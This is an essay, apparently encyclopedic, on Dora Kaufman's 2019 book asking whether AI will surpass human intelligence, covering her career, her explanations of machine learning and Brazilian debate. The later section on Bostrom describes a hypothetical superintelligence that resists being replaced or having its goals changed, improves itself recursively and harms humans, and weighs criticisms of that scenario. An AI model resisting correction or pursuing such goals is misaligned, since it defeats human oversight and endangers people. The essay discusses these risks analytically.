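# Dora Kaufman's 2019 book on whether artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence

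## The book, its author and its reception in Brazil

*A inteligência artificial irá suplantar a inteligência humana?* ("Will artificial intelligence supplant human intelligence?") is a 2019 book by Dora Kaufman, a Brazilian researcher who studies the social and ethical effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Estação das Letras e Cores published it in the Coleção Interrogações, a series of introductory books that each take a disputed question as their title. Kaufman trained in communication studies, not computer science. The book came out about three years before ChatGPT, when the AI most people encountered in daily life recommended films or recognised faces.

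Two English-language biographies, the Wilson Center's *Dora Kaufman* and Rio2C's *Dora Kaufman*, translate the verb in the title as "surpass". The Portuguese *suplantar* has that sense, but it can also mean taking someone's place, so the title can be read as at least two questions. These questions differ because a machine can outdo people at a task without taking their jobs, and an employer can replace people with a machine that does the work worse.

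### Kaufman's career

Kaufman earned a doctorate in digital media at the School of Communications and Arts of the University of São Paulo (USP), with a research period at the Sorbonne in Paris. She then held two postdoctoral posts, first at COPPE, the graduate engineering institute of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, and then in the Technologies of Intelligence and Digital Design (TIDD) programme at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP). She now teaches in the TIDD programme, writes a column for the business magazine *Época Negócios* and contributes to the newspapers *O Globo* and *Valor Econômico*.

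Kaufman edited an issue of TIDD's journal of cognitive technologies, TECCOGS (2018), which contains a fuller note on her career. She was a visiting researcher and lecturer in the computer science department of New York University's Courant Institute in 2009 and 2010, and at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin in 2015. She also belonged to an AI study group at USP's Institute of Advanced Studies. In 2018, a year before the book, she was still a postdoctoral researcher at PUC-SP.

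The same few people were involved in Kaufman's work for years. Lucia Santaella, a semiotician at PUC-SP, was one of the journal's two scientific directors in 2018 and coordinated the series in which the book appeared. Kaufman's issue of the journal opened with an interview with Davi Geiger, a computer scientist at the Courant Institute, and its first article was by Fabio Cozman, a professor of engineering at USP. In 2022, Cozman wrote the preface and Geiger the afterword to Kaufman's later and much longer book, *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* ("Demystifying artificial intelligence"). Kaufman was a communication scholar, but she talked regularly with people who build AI systems.

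### What is known about the book

The evidence on the 2019 book comes from a handful of short texts. In *Uma inquestionável e inconveniente verdade factual*, Rebouças, a communication professor at the Federal University of Espírito Santo, reviews another volume in the same series. The review identifies the book's publisher and series and lists its title, but does not name its author. Kaufman is named as the author in her biographies and in the author's note to Santaella and Kaufman's 2024 article on generative AI, *A inteligência artificial generativa como quarta ferida narcísica do humano*. The 2018 journal issue is the nearest source for her views around the time she wrote the book. None of these texts gives the book's length, its table of contents or its answer to the question on the cover.

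Rebouças counts seven titles in the series, four in communication and three in philosophy. The communication books are about whether democracy can exist without factual truth, whether post-truth is true or false, whether the crisis of journalism has a solution and whether video games are addictive. Rebouças lists the AI book under philosophy, with books on whether the human condition is a monstrosity and whether the advance of science could put an end to philosophy. This is a slightly odd category for an author with a doctorate in digital media. It suggests that the title was meant in the series as a question about what human beings are, more than about an industry.

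According to Rebouças, Santaella said the series was meant to address urgent questions that challenge society and to connect their political, cultural, technological, psychological and educational sides. Rebouças calls the series propaedeutic, meaning that it prepares readers for serious study of a subject, and compares it with Primeiros Passos ("First Steps"), a series from the publisher Brasiliense that became famous in the 1980s and ran to 312 titles. Santaella had written its volume on semiotics. The short books were very influential among Brazilian students. Sayad, in *Inteligência artificial e pensamento crítico*, which grew out of a master's thesis Kaufman supervised, likens studying under Santaella and a colleague to reading a Primeiros Passos volume at fifteen.

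The Primeiros Passos titles that Rebouças cites are questions of definition, such as "what is socialism" and "what is ideology", whereas those in Interrogações are mostly yes-or-no questions, which leads readers to expect a verdict. The surviving notices don't show whether Kaufman gave one in 2019 or analyzed the question itself instead.

Kaufman probably wrote the book for students and academics outside computing and for the general public. She had much the same aim the year before, when she wrote in her TECCOGS editorial that the issue should give researchers, especially those in the social sciences and humanities, enough basic understanding to orient themselves in what she calls the "data society".

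The best guide to the length of Kaufman's book is Santaella's own volume on post-truth. Habowski, Conte and Milbradt (2020), in *A pós-verdade é verdadeira ou falsa?*, list that volume at 98 pages and date it 2019, while São Thiago, in *A veracidade no contexto contemporâneo*, lists the same title at 75 pages and dates it 2018. If Kaufman's book kept to the same format, it could be read in an afternoon.

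### Narrow AI, strong AI and superintelligence

The answer to the title question depends on which kind of machine the reader has in mind. Writers on the subject usually distinguish three kinds.

Narrow AI, also called weak AI, is a system built to perform a particular task. Kaufman's 2018 editorial describes it as the development of algorithms and techniques for solving given problems. A program that can only recommend music is narrow, however well it works. The word "weak" is misleading because it refers to the system's range, and a narrow system may be far better than any person at its one task.

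Strong AI is a hypothetical machine with the general range of human intelligence, able to move from one kind of problem to another as people do. The American philosopher John Searle, who popularized the term in 1980, used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, and writers who follow him make consciousness part of the definition. The choice of definition matters for Kaufman's question because a machine that matched people on every test would be strong AI under the first definition but might not be under the second.

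The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in practically all domains of interest. Kaufman quoted this definition in her interview with Geiger, so she was using it by 2018. It is a much stricter standard than strong AI, because a machine that only equalled people in every domain would not meet it. The definition does not refer to consciousness.

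These terms divide the title's question into several questions of very different difficulty. Narrow systems had already surpassed human performance at some tasks by 2019, and nobody seriously disputed this. It was an open question whether a machine would match human intelligence in general, and even less certain whether one would far surpass it. Kaufman writes in her editorial that strong AI was still considered fiction, but that it was the subject of international debate and a vast literature because of what it might do to humanity. She cautiously reports a common opinion about the state of the art and does not say that strong AI is impossible.

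The distinction stayed in use in Brazil after the book was published. In *Por que ainda não saímos da era da inteligência artificial "fraca"* ("Why we have not yet left the era of 'weak' artificial intelligence"), an article from the São Paulo business school Insper, Yoshida cites professor Luciano Silva's view that AI had not yet equalled human intelligence and was far from surpassing it.

### Why Brazilians were asking in 2018 and 2019

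A professor of digital communication at USP had already raised this worry in a lurid newspaper column in June 2014, *Suicídio por Inteligência Artificial* ("Suicide by Artificial Intelligence") (Radfahrer, 2014). The column asked readers to imagine, as a possible near future, a human race that had decided to die out but was too cowardly to kill itself, so it built the perfect psychopath to do it.

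By 2018 AI had become much more visible. In her editorial, Kaufman credits this to the results of deep learning, the technique behind most of the period's advances, and says that AI now ran through almost every activity on the planet. Her questions to Geiger give a fair picture of what an informed Brazilian was hearing. She mentions warnings from researchers, activists, celebrities and even the heads of technology companies, and raises the problems of biased systems and of legislators who know little about the subject and cannot keep up with it. She says that experts disagree about the future of AI, but that research points to a high probability that superintelligence will arrive within the twenty-first century. She asks whether it makes sense to invest in an autonomous intelligence outside human control.

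Geiger responded to the forecast with the example of the atomic bomb, which had shown that people can use science to destroy but had also, perhaps, kept powerful countries from fighting each other directly. He saw a choice between repressing people's curiosity to understand their own brains and build an artificial intelligence, and letting the research continue while also investing in ways to control its destructive side. He preferred to believe in the second. He did not dispute the forecast or offer a date, and his answer, which concerns what people should do, largely assumes that such an intelligence can be built.

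The rest of the issue dealt with the same concerns. Cozman's article described utopias and dystopias of AI and ended with what he called a "realistic utopia". Another contributor asked whether a machine can desire. The issue also included a review of *Homo Deus*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's bestseller about the future of humanity.

There was also a market for the subject outside the journal. Globo Livros published *Inteligência artificial* (Lee, 2019), a translation of a book by the Taiwanese-born investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, with a subtitle about how robots were changing the way people love, work and live. It had reached a third reprint by 2020. *Público* (Calasans, 2019) documents a meeting on ethics and governance in AI at USP on 13 September 2019. The USP computer scientist Valdemar Setzer lectured on the problems of AI to an international congress of secretaries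 in 2019. He later expanded the accompanying article into *'Inteligência' artificial e 'aprendizado' de máquina*, with "intelligence" and "learning" in quotation marks to show his scepticism.

### Reception

Little is documented about how Kaufman's book was received. Rebouças lists it without comment. Press coverage and interviews from the launch could add more, and some coverage is quite plausible because Kaufman also writes for newspapers and magazines.

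Other volumes in the series received more attention from academic journals. Rebouças reviewed the one on democracy and factual truth, by the journalist and USP professor Eugênio Bucci. Santaella's book on post-truth drew at least three reviews: the two that disagree about its length, and *A pós-verdade é verdadeira ou falsa?* (Conte, Habowski and Pugens, 2022), in *Athenea Digital*. Habowski and Conte both contributed to two of the three, so the interest was less widespread than the count suggests, but it was still more than the AI volume is known to have received.

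The political moment may explain some of this. Brazil had elected Jair Bolsonaro president in 2018, and Rebouças opens with the lies of governments in Brazil and the United States and how hard it is for citizens to know whom to believe. Communication scholars in 2019 had a more urgent reason to review books about falsehood than a book about whether machines would one day surpass human intelligence.

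Later sources mention the book mainly in notes about Kaufman. The Wilson Center, Rio2C and the 2024 article all list it with *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* as one of her two main titles. To support the article's explanation of machine learning, however, Santaella and Kaufman cite Kaufman's 2022 publication.

The academic reviews are of Kaufman's later book, published by Autêntica. *KAUFMAN, Dora. Desmistificando a inteligência artificial* (Suaiden, 2022) is a two-page notice by a retired professor of information science at the University of Brasília. *AI, human skills and the "feared" ethics* (Magalhães, 2025), by a master's student in communication at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais, appeared nearly three years later. Magalhães credits Kaufman with deconstructing exaggerated fears and with the view that AI has advanced statistical ability but no intelligence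 of its own.

That verdict and the 2018 remark about strong AI as fiction suggest, but do not establish, that the 2019 book answered its title question with a no. *Desmistificando* is a different work, more than 300 pages long, in twelve thematic parts. One part covers the use of AI against covid-19, so at least some of the book concerns events after the earlier one went to press. Kaufman could also have changed her mind in the three years between them.

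## How Kaufman explains machine learning and its limits

Kaufman and Santaella (2020), in *O papel dos algoritmos de inteligência artificial nas redes sociais*, quote Kaufman's statement on page 25 of the 2019 book that anyone who uses a computing device today, in whatever form, is probably also using a deep learning process. Kaufman had already written almost the same sentence in *Deep learning* (2018). The 2020 article also cites the book for an argument about customers' tastes and tacit knowledge that Kaufman had made in 2018. The 2018 article is therefore probably a fair guide to how the book explains the technology, at least where the two overlap.

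Kaufman describes systems that had become extremely good at prediction but lacked most of what people mean by intelligence. Both the ability and the limitation result from how the systems learn.

### Why programmers could not write the rules

A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. This works for payroll, because somebody can state the rules. People recognise faces easily but cannot explain how they do it, so a programmer cannot write the rules for that task. This is what Kaufman means by tacit knowledge.

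A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. Suppose a programmer defines a face as two dark patches above a lighter ridge. The rule fails when the person turns sideways, puts on sunglasses or steps into the shade, because nearly every number in the grid changes. The programmer then has to add another rule for each failure, and nobody has a complete list of them.

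Tastes pose a problem of scale. Amazon cannot write the preferences of all its customers into a program, and Facebook does not know how to write one that picks the best updates for each user. Netflix might stock 100,000 DVD titles, but customers who could not find what suited them would fall back on the hits. Amazon at first compared samples of customers with one another, with limited results. From 1998 it looked for associations between the products themselves, using all its data. When the company compared these recommendations with those of its human editors, the ones drawn from data sold far more. (Kaufman takes the story from *Big Data*, a 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier. It is a story about machine learning in general, and she does not always keep that apart from deep learning.)

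In machine learning, the programmer asks whether a picture resembles pictures the system has already processed, instead of asking what the features of a cat are. The system can answer this from examples even when nobody can state a rule. Kaufman quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who writes that computers now program themselves. That is a bit strong, because people still choose the examples, the goal and, as Kaufman herself points out, the number of layers.

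### From edges to whole objects

A deep network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and, unless the sum is too low, passes a number on. The weights, or connection strengths, hold whatever the network has learned. Kaufman says deep networks usually have 10 to 30 layers, though the most advanced image recogniser she knew of, from Microsoft, had 152.

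In image recognition, units in the first layer respond to edges and corners, places where the brightness changes sharply. Units in the middle layers respond to combinations of edges, such as the curve and corners that make up an eye. The last layers combine these parts into a whole face or cat. Kaufman compares the process with leafing through an unknown family's photo album until one starts to recognise the people in it.

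The layers of a deep network take on different tasks during training because this reduces errors, not because anyone assigns them. Kaufman's wording could suggest otherwise, since she writes that the layers "look for" edges and "interpret" features. Caticha, in *Representações internas e processamento de informação em redes neurais*, instead describes a deep network as building and rebuilding internal representations as information moves through it.

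### How training corrects errors

Kaufman describes supervised learning, in which trainers supply examples with the right answers and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network gives the required results. She calls this trial and error, but the adjustments are less haphazard than that phrase implies, as even a single unit with two inputs shows.

Let the inputs be 1 and 0.5 and the weights 0.2 and 0.4. The output is 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.6. The rule for correcting a weight is:

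new weight = old weight + learning rate × error × input

The learning rate sets the size of the step. At a rate of 0.1, the first weight becomes 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.26, and the second becomes 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.43. The first weight changes more because its input was larger and had more influence on the output. With the new weights, the unit gives 0.26 + 0.215 = 0.475, which is closer but still wrong.

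The error has fallen from 0.6 to 0.525, a drop of one eighth. Each further round on the same example removes an eighth of the remaining error, so after ten rounds the output is about 0.84. Trainers keep the steps small because a real network has to fit many examples, and a large correction for one picture could make its answers for others worse.

The units in the middle layers of a network have no correct values to be compared with. Backpropagation, which Kaufman traces to a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, therefore starts from the error at the output and calculates backwards, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. It then changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. According to Kaufman, the method only began to give striking results between 2006 and 2010, when there were enough data, faster computers and better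 algorithms.

### One task and little understanding

By 2019 this clearly worked well. On ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, the error rate of the best networks had fallen to about 3.6 percent, compared with roughly 5 percent for a person. Kaufman and Santaella also report that IBM's Watson diagnosed lung cancer correctly in 90 percent of cases and doctors in 50 percent, but they don't cite a study, which they should for so large a difference. They cite Kaufman's book for the more speculative hope that tiny robots might one day travel through the bloodstream and destroy cancer cells.

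The winning ImageNet model was still narrow AI. It could label a picture of a cat but could not answer a question about what cats eat. Training had fitted its weights to a single goal that people chose, and a new task usually required new examples and more training. Language models would later challenge this limit more than the others.

Drawing on an interview with the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, Kaufman and Santaella write that AI systems lacked the essence of human intelligence, the ability to understand meaning. The systems also had no intuition and could not form abstract concepts, draw analogies or generalise. They could not learn how the world works by watching it, the way a child learns that objects fall and that a toy behind a cushion still exists.

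The best argument that AI was still far from human intelligence is that tests like ImageNet, which have a fixed goal and plentiful examples, measure what machine learning does well. They hardly measure the ability to cope when the goal is unclear or examples are few, which is a large part of human intelligence.

### Correlation and Google Flu Trends

Kaufman describes deep learning as a way to make predictions from correlations, finding patterns in data without identifying causes. She mostly presents this as an advantage. Researchers used to test a few hypotheses chosen before collecting data, and now they could find connections nobody had thought of.

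Kaufman's main example is Google Flu Trends. In February 2008 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found a rise in flu cases in the eastern United States. Google said it had detected more searches about flu symptoms two weeks before the agency's report. Its philanthropic arm then built a warning system that correlated the frequency of certain searches with the spread of flu over time and by region. She writes that this changed how people thought about using data.

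The system later failed badly. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's figure. It also missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season. Kaufman, writing four years after the *Science* paper, mentions none of this.

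Lazer and colleagues attribute part of the failure to how Google chose its search terms. The engineers looked through 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points on flu. With so many candidates, some will match by chance, and others because they rise in the same season as flu. Searches about high school basketball also rise in winter, and the engineers had to remove such terms by hand. Google also kept changing its search service, which altered what people typed whether or not they were ill.

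Google Flu Trends, Kaufman's success story, is better evidence for the limits she describes than for the power of big data. A correlation is useful as long as whatever produced it stays the same, and a system that has only the correlation gives no warning when that changes. But Flu Trends was a fairly simple statistical model, not a deep network, and its estimates improved when Lazer's team combined them with the CDC's slightly older figures. Its record is a reason to keep checking such forecasts against other data, though it does not show that a machine can never learn about causes.

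### Data and bias

Kaufman (2021), in *Inteligência Artificial e os desafios éticos*, cites the 2019 book for four limits of the technique. It needs abundant data and powerful hardware, its models are opaque, and its results can be biased by the developer's decisions or by poor training data. This citation is the most specific evidence available of the book's discussion of limits.

The 2018 article opens with a case of bias. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor and former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, learned from a colleague that Google's advertising service was showing advertisements with her name that suggested she had been arrested. When she searched for another colleague, Adam Tanner, an advertisement from the same company appeared without suggesting an arrest. She then tested racially associated names. Kaufman reports that in the 2013 study, a stereotypically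 black name was 25 percent more likely to bring up an advertisement about an arrest record, a statistically significant difference.

Kaufman concludes that the search system was clearly reproducing society's racial prejudices. The disparity is real, but its cause is harder to establish. The advertiser may have matched its wording to certain names, or the system may have learned from users' clicks which wording drew more interest. Either would produce the same pattern of advertisements, but only in the second case would a machine have learned a prejudice from data. Kaufman also uses the case to introduce deep learning without showing that a deep network chose the advertisements.

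In 2021 Kaufman cites firmer evidence from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested about 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images of over eight million people. Most of the algorithms performed unequally across demographic groups. In some cases they misidentified Asian and African American faces up to 100 times more often than those of white men.

Kaufman argues that bias can enter when developers choose a model's variables, though people often blame the data alone for such results. The data may then leave out part of the population, or describe it accurately along with its prejudices. The people who label the examples also make mistakes, and some data are never collected. At the end of March 2020, only six of the twenty countries worst hit by covid-19 published their figures by sex, so a model trained on the other countries' figures could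 not have detected a difference between men and women. In a chapter title in a 2022 book, Kaufman makes the general point that a training database is not a sausage and the quality of the ingredients is critical.

### Opacity

The two-input unit also shows where opacity comes from. If training continued on that one example, the weights would settle at 0.68 and 0.64, but weights of 1 and 0 would also give the right answer. The final numbers depend on where the weights started, and they do not give a reason for the answer. Anyone can still follow a calculation with two weights, but a deep network can have millions, and each layer works on the increasingly abstract results of the one before.

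Kaufman explains that in image recognition, the training process determines how much each pixel counts, and developers cannot easily reconstruct why a picture led to a particular answer. She reports that more accurate models tend to be less transparent. How much this lack of transparency matters depends on the use, since a bad film recommendation does far less harm than a bad recommendation in a hospital.

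Opacity is a good reason not to let such a system decide alone, but a weaker reason to rank machines below people, because nobody knows exactly how or what people learn either, as Davi Geiger told Kaufman in 2018.

### The comparison with the brain

Kaufman prefers to say that the brain inspired intelligent machines. She warns that they do not reproduce its workings, which scientists understand too poorly to copy. Yet a page later she calls the processes in brains and machines similar and compares the retina to a camera's sensor.

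Some of her neuroscience is also shaky. She gives the brain ten areas of about 140 million neurons each, or 1.4 billion in all, about a sixtieth of the usual estimate of 86 billion. The warning itself is sound, and it helps counter the idea that a "neural network" must think as people do. But it does not settle how capable such a network can become, because a machine can outperform people by using a different method, as a pocket calculator does at multiplication.

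### Limits of 2019 and limits of machines

Most of these limits are specific to the systems of the time. The need for data and hardware is a matter of cost, and better data can reduce some biases. Kaufman generally limits her claims to that period, writing that deep learning worked in restricted domains at its "current" stage and that strong AI was "still" fiction. In 2018 she wrote that there were strong signs that machines would one day build other intelligent machines without a person deciding the design.

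Kaufman makes two claims that apply to more than the systems of her day. By 2021 she thought that machine learning's opacity exceeded human cognitive capacity, so having experts do the explaining would not help. This is a prediction about what researchers can achieve, and she notes that specialists were working on the problem. She also claims that the ability to understand meaning is the essence of human intelligence and that machines lack it by nature. If so, more data and more layers will not help. But LeCun's list describes what the systems of 2018 could not yet do, and LeCun was trying to build machines that could.

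The article Kaufman and Santaella submitted in May 2019, the year the book came out, contains the clearest statement of Kaufman's position at the time. They side with LeCun, Hinton, Geiger and several others, writing that there was no real indication that superintelligence would be achieved. This is more sceptical than the forecast Kaufman had put to Geiger a year earlier, but it is still a judgement about the evidence in 2019. They do not offer an argument about what understanding is and why a machine cannot have it, which they would have needed to show that no machine could ever achieve superintelligence.

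## The claim that machines will surpass human intelligence

Kaufman and Santaella wrote in 2019 that there was no real indication of superintelligence, judging by the systems of the day. Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, agrees that such systems came nowhere near an adult's understanding of the world. He still argues for the opposite conclusion, starting from the brain, the speed of computers and the possibility that a machine could redesign itself.

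Brazilian readers could learn about Bostrom's argument before *Superintelligence* (2014) came out in a Brazilian edition in 2018. In February 2016, the website of IHU, an institute at the university Unisinos, profiled Bostrom and mentioned that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had endorsed the book (IHU, 2016). *A superinteligência de Bostrom* (Quaresma, 2018) is a long, sympathetic review of the book, published in the issue of TECCOGS that followed Kaufman's.

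### Bostrom's argument

The brain is a physical object that produces intelligence, so a physical system can be intelligent. Bostrom takes this as strong support for the view that people can build an intelligent machine. He admits that the argument can't be used to predict when they will, because nobody can say how fast neuroscience will advance.

Bostrom also sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level. The volume of the skull and the energy the body can supply limit a human brain to a little under 100 billion neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse. His simplest example is a program that reproduces a whole brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Quaresma points out that nobody had anything like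 such a program. Digital minds would have other advantages, since their owners could edit them, copy them and let them share memories.

Bostrom next imagines a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. At first its programmers make most of the improvements. Eventually the program understands its own workings well enough to design a better version, which is then better at designing the next one. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, called the result an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom thinks superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI fairly quickly. In the fastest case he considers, it would take minutes, hours or days, too little time for anyone to prepare a response.

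A superintelligent machine need not share human goals. Bostrom sees no reason to expect love, hatred or pride in an AI unless its builders work hard to put them there. The danger is that it would pursue whatever goal it had with enormous ability. In Quaresma's example, a system built to end the ecological crisis concludes that exterminating people is the most efficient method. Bostrom compares humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He expects humanity to have only one chance to get the goals right, because a hostile superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

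The philosopher João Lourenço Fabiano told IHU that the risk was creating any one of more than a trillion possible superintelligences that would harm people. That number can't come from a count, and it would matter less if engineers had good ways of choosing among designs. Bostrom's "control problem" is whether they have such ways.

The rapid rise is the weakest step in the argument. The brain is good evidence that machine intelligence is possible, but not that each improvement would make the next one easier. Later improvements could be much harder. Even if Bostrom is wrong about the rapid rise, machines could still surpass people, because greater speed and easy copying might be enough.

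### What experts expected

Müller and Bostrom published one of the surveys available when Kaufman wrote, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they questioned attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly strong AI), members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited researchers in the field. Of the about 550 people they contacted, 170 replied.

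They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of such a machine existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They then estimated the chance that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that milestone, and within thirty.

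| Group | Replies | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Superintelligence within 30 years | Bad or extremely bad for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| Most cited researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
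| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The last column gives averages, and the other estimates are medians. The overall median estimate for superintelligence within two years was 10 percent, so most respondents did not expect Bostrom's fast scenario.

Participants in the AGI conferences gave 42 percent of the replies and were by far the most confident that superintelligence would follow. The most cited researchers were evenly split on whether it would. People who thought the whole idea was confused may also have declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for this, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, which gave no sign that sceptics had stayed away but were far too few to settle the question.

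The wording probably mattered as well. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants were asked when machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". About 41 percent chose "never", and as many chose more than fifty years. In the later survey, only 4 percent chose "never" when asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of existing. The two groups differed, so the comparison is loose, but a machine that does most jobs is much easier to imagine than one that reproduces every aspect of a mind.

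### Kaufman's three statements

Kaufman told Geiger in 2018 that *pesquisas* gave superintelligence a high probability this century. The Portuguese word can mean research or surveys. She probably meant polls like this one, because she quotes Bostrom's definition in the same question.

Müller and Bostrom did not ask about the year 2100, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For the most cited researchers, a 90 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2070 and a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within the following thirty years multiply to a 45 percent chance of superintelligence by 2100. The same calculation for all respondents gives about 68 percent by 2105. Multiplying medians is crude, and the results may be too low, since high-level machine intelligence could arrive as early as 2040, leaving sixty years for superintelligence to follow by 2100. Still, "high" describes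 the estimate for the whole sample better than the one for the leading researchers.

Kaufman's other two statements are in her article for the same issue of TECCOGS. She writes that strong AI "is still fiction" and that machines will one day build other intelligent machines without human arbitration. In context, the second statement is much narrower than Bostrom's idea of seed AI, though it sounds similar. Kaufman has just explained that a human operator decides how many layers a network has, and she predicts that machines will take over such decisions. A program could make those decisions and remain narrow AI. The forecast may not be hers, because according to a note at the end of the passage, Geiger supplied the content.

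The three statements are therefore consistent, but only just. Strong AI can be fiction in 2018 and likely by 2100, and in the interview Kaufman was reporting a forecast without endorsing it. But "fiction" is an odd word for something experts think will probably exist within a lifetime. The statements suggest that she had not yet decided how seriously to take the forecast. She kept the "still" in a chapter title in her 2022 book, which describes the technology as advancing fast but still far from the human condition.

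Geiger replies to the forecast by saying that people should continue the research and invest in controlling its destructive side, which is consistent with his other answers. He defines intelligence as all the functions of the brain, and artificial intelligence as building machines that have functions performed by animal brains. That definition does not rule out machines reaching human intelligence. He thinks people should judge machines as they judge each other, by well-designed tests, and he expected AI to grow exponentially over the following ten years.

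He also thought machines were easier to control than people, partly because software does not change unless someone wants to change it. This is reasonable for a face recognition program but would not hold for a program that rewrites itself, the case Bostrom worries about most.

### Why Cozman put subtler harms first

Cozman's article in TECCOGS describes two catastrophic futures. In one, machines malfunction or turn malicious, as in the *Terminator* films. In the other, from Bostrom, a superintelligence comes to see people as a nuisance, like a swarm of mosquitoes. Cozman considers both closer to thought experiments than to real possibilities, because the AI of 2018 could not plan on a global scale, negotiate with any sophistication or take over equipment that could harm large populations.

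Cozman's main reason for leaving catastrophe aside, however, is that he thinks subtler dystopias would very probably arrive first. People would lose their privacy, and algorithms nobody understood would make discriminatory decisions about them. Workers might have to keep changing professions as machines became more capable, while the machines' owners took most of the income. He points out that some of this had already begun, for instance in opaque banking systems.

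He was just as worried that Brazil would overreact. If medical associations banned the automatic reading of X-rays, no Brazilian company could develop the technology, and patients without access to a doctor would soon send their X-rays abroad. His "realistic utopia" combines higher productivity with laws against abuses, very few machine failures and a fairer distribution of opportunities.

Cozman's order of events is sound if AI improves gradually. But if Bostrom's fastest scenario is right, a laboratory could go from an unremarkable system to an uncontrollable one before society has dealt with the subtler harms. Those harms needed attention in 2018 whether Cozman or Bostrom was right about the future.

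### Two criticisms of Bostrom's view

The most direct attack on Bostrom in a Brazilian journal is Calisi's (2020) Italian-language article *Superintelligenze digitali*, which argues that Bostrom transfers human abilities to machines without showing that information processing can reproduce them. Calisi holds that recursive self-improvement describes how human science and culture advance, and that no machine had ever done it. Calisi argues that neural networks improve only within a part of the system that programmers have marked out, and that their gains level off. Applying an old strategy to a new situation requires additional information, which must come from outside or from rules that programmers wrote earlier, so in Calisi's view the machine has not improved itself in either case.

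Bostrom has a good answer to part of this. He warns against expecting human feelings in machines, and a system could be dangerous without them. Calisi's argument about information would also rule out human learning, since people too get information from outside and are born with brains they did not design. Bostrom's seed AI would also take in outside information, since he expects an advanced system to absorb centuries of human knowledge from the internet. The point about gains levelling off is stronger, because Bostrom's argument needs improvement to continue across many versions, and in 2020 he could not point to a system that had managed it.

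Furtado and Evangelista (2025), communication scholars at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, make a different kind of criticism in *Inteligência Artificial Geral*. They draw on the Brazilian philosopher Álvaro Vieira Pinto, who wrote in the 1960s and 1970s that the owners of technologies present them as cures for everything while using them to dominate others. They treat the belief that AI can surpass human cognition (*suplantar*, the verb in Kaufman's title) as part of the ideology that gives technology companies their authority. They write that people argue about whether general AI is feasible but seldom about whether it is inevitable, while its development already worsens the exploitation of workers, the invasion of privacy and environmental damage.

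Furtado and Evangelista are criticizing the wider case for general AI, especially as OpenAI and the researcher Ben Goertzel make it, but their point about inevitability applies to Bostrom too. The best reply is that a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Bostrom also presents superintelligence mainly as a danger, which does little to promote it. Still, Furtado and Evangelista are right that the forecasts take for granted that people will choose to build such a machine. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would carry on, so the survey could not measure the chance that people would decide against building one. Kaufman raised that choice when she asked Geiger whether investing in an autonomous intelligence made sense. Deciding against it would be difficult to put into practice because many countries would have to cooperate. In *Singularity and Coordination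 Problems*, Oliveira and Corrêa say that global society's biggest problem in managing existential risks is its inability to coordinate.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether intelligence is performance or understanding. Bostrom's definition and Geiger's tests concern what a machine can do. For Kaufman and Santaella, a machine that does not grasp meaning lacks the essence of intelligence, however well it performs. In her editorial, Kaufman summarises another contributor's view that a computer can be competent at a task without comprehending it. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether such a machine had surpassed anyone. Whether a machine can *suplantar* someone in the other sense, taking their place, depends on its performance.

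The two sides also disagree about whether learning from data can become general. Geiger expected all AI systems to improve with more data, more computing power and better algorithms. Calisi holds that no set of rules fixed in advance can produce generalisation, and Bostrom accepts that a crucial insight might be missing. When experts were asked in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, more chose cognitive science (48 percent) and neural networks (40 percent) than large datasets (36 percent). A single system that did well in many fields, including at tasks outside its training, would be strong evidence for Geiger's view.

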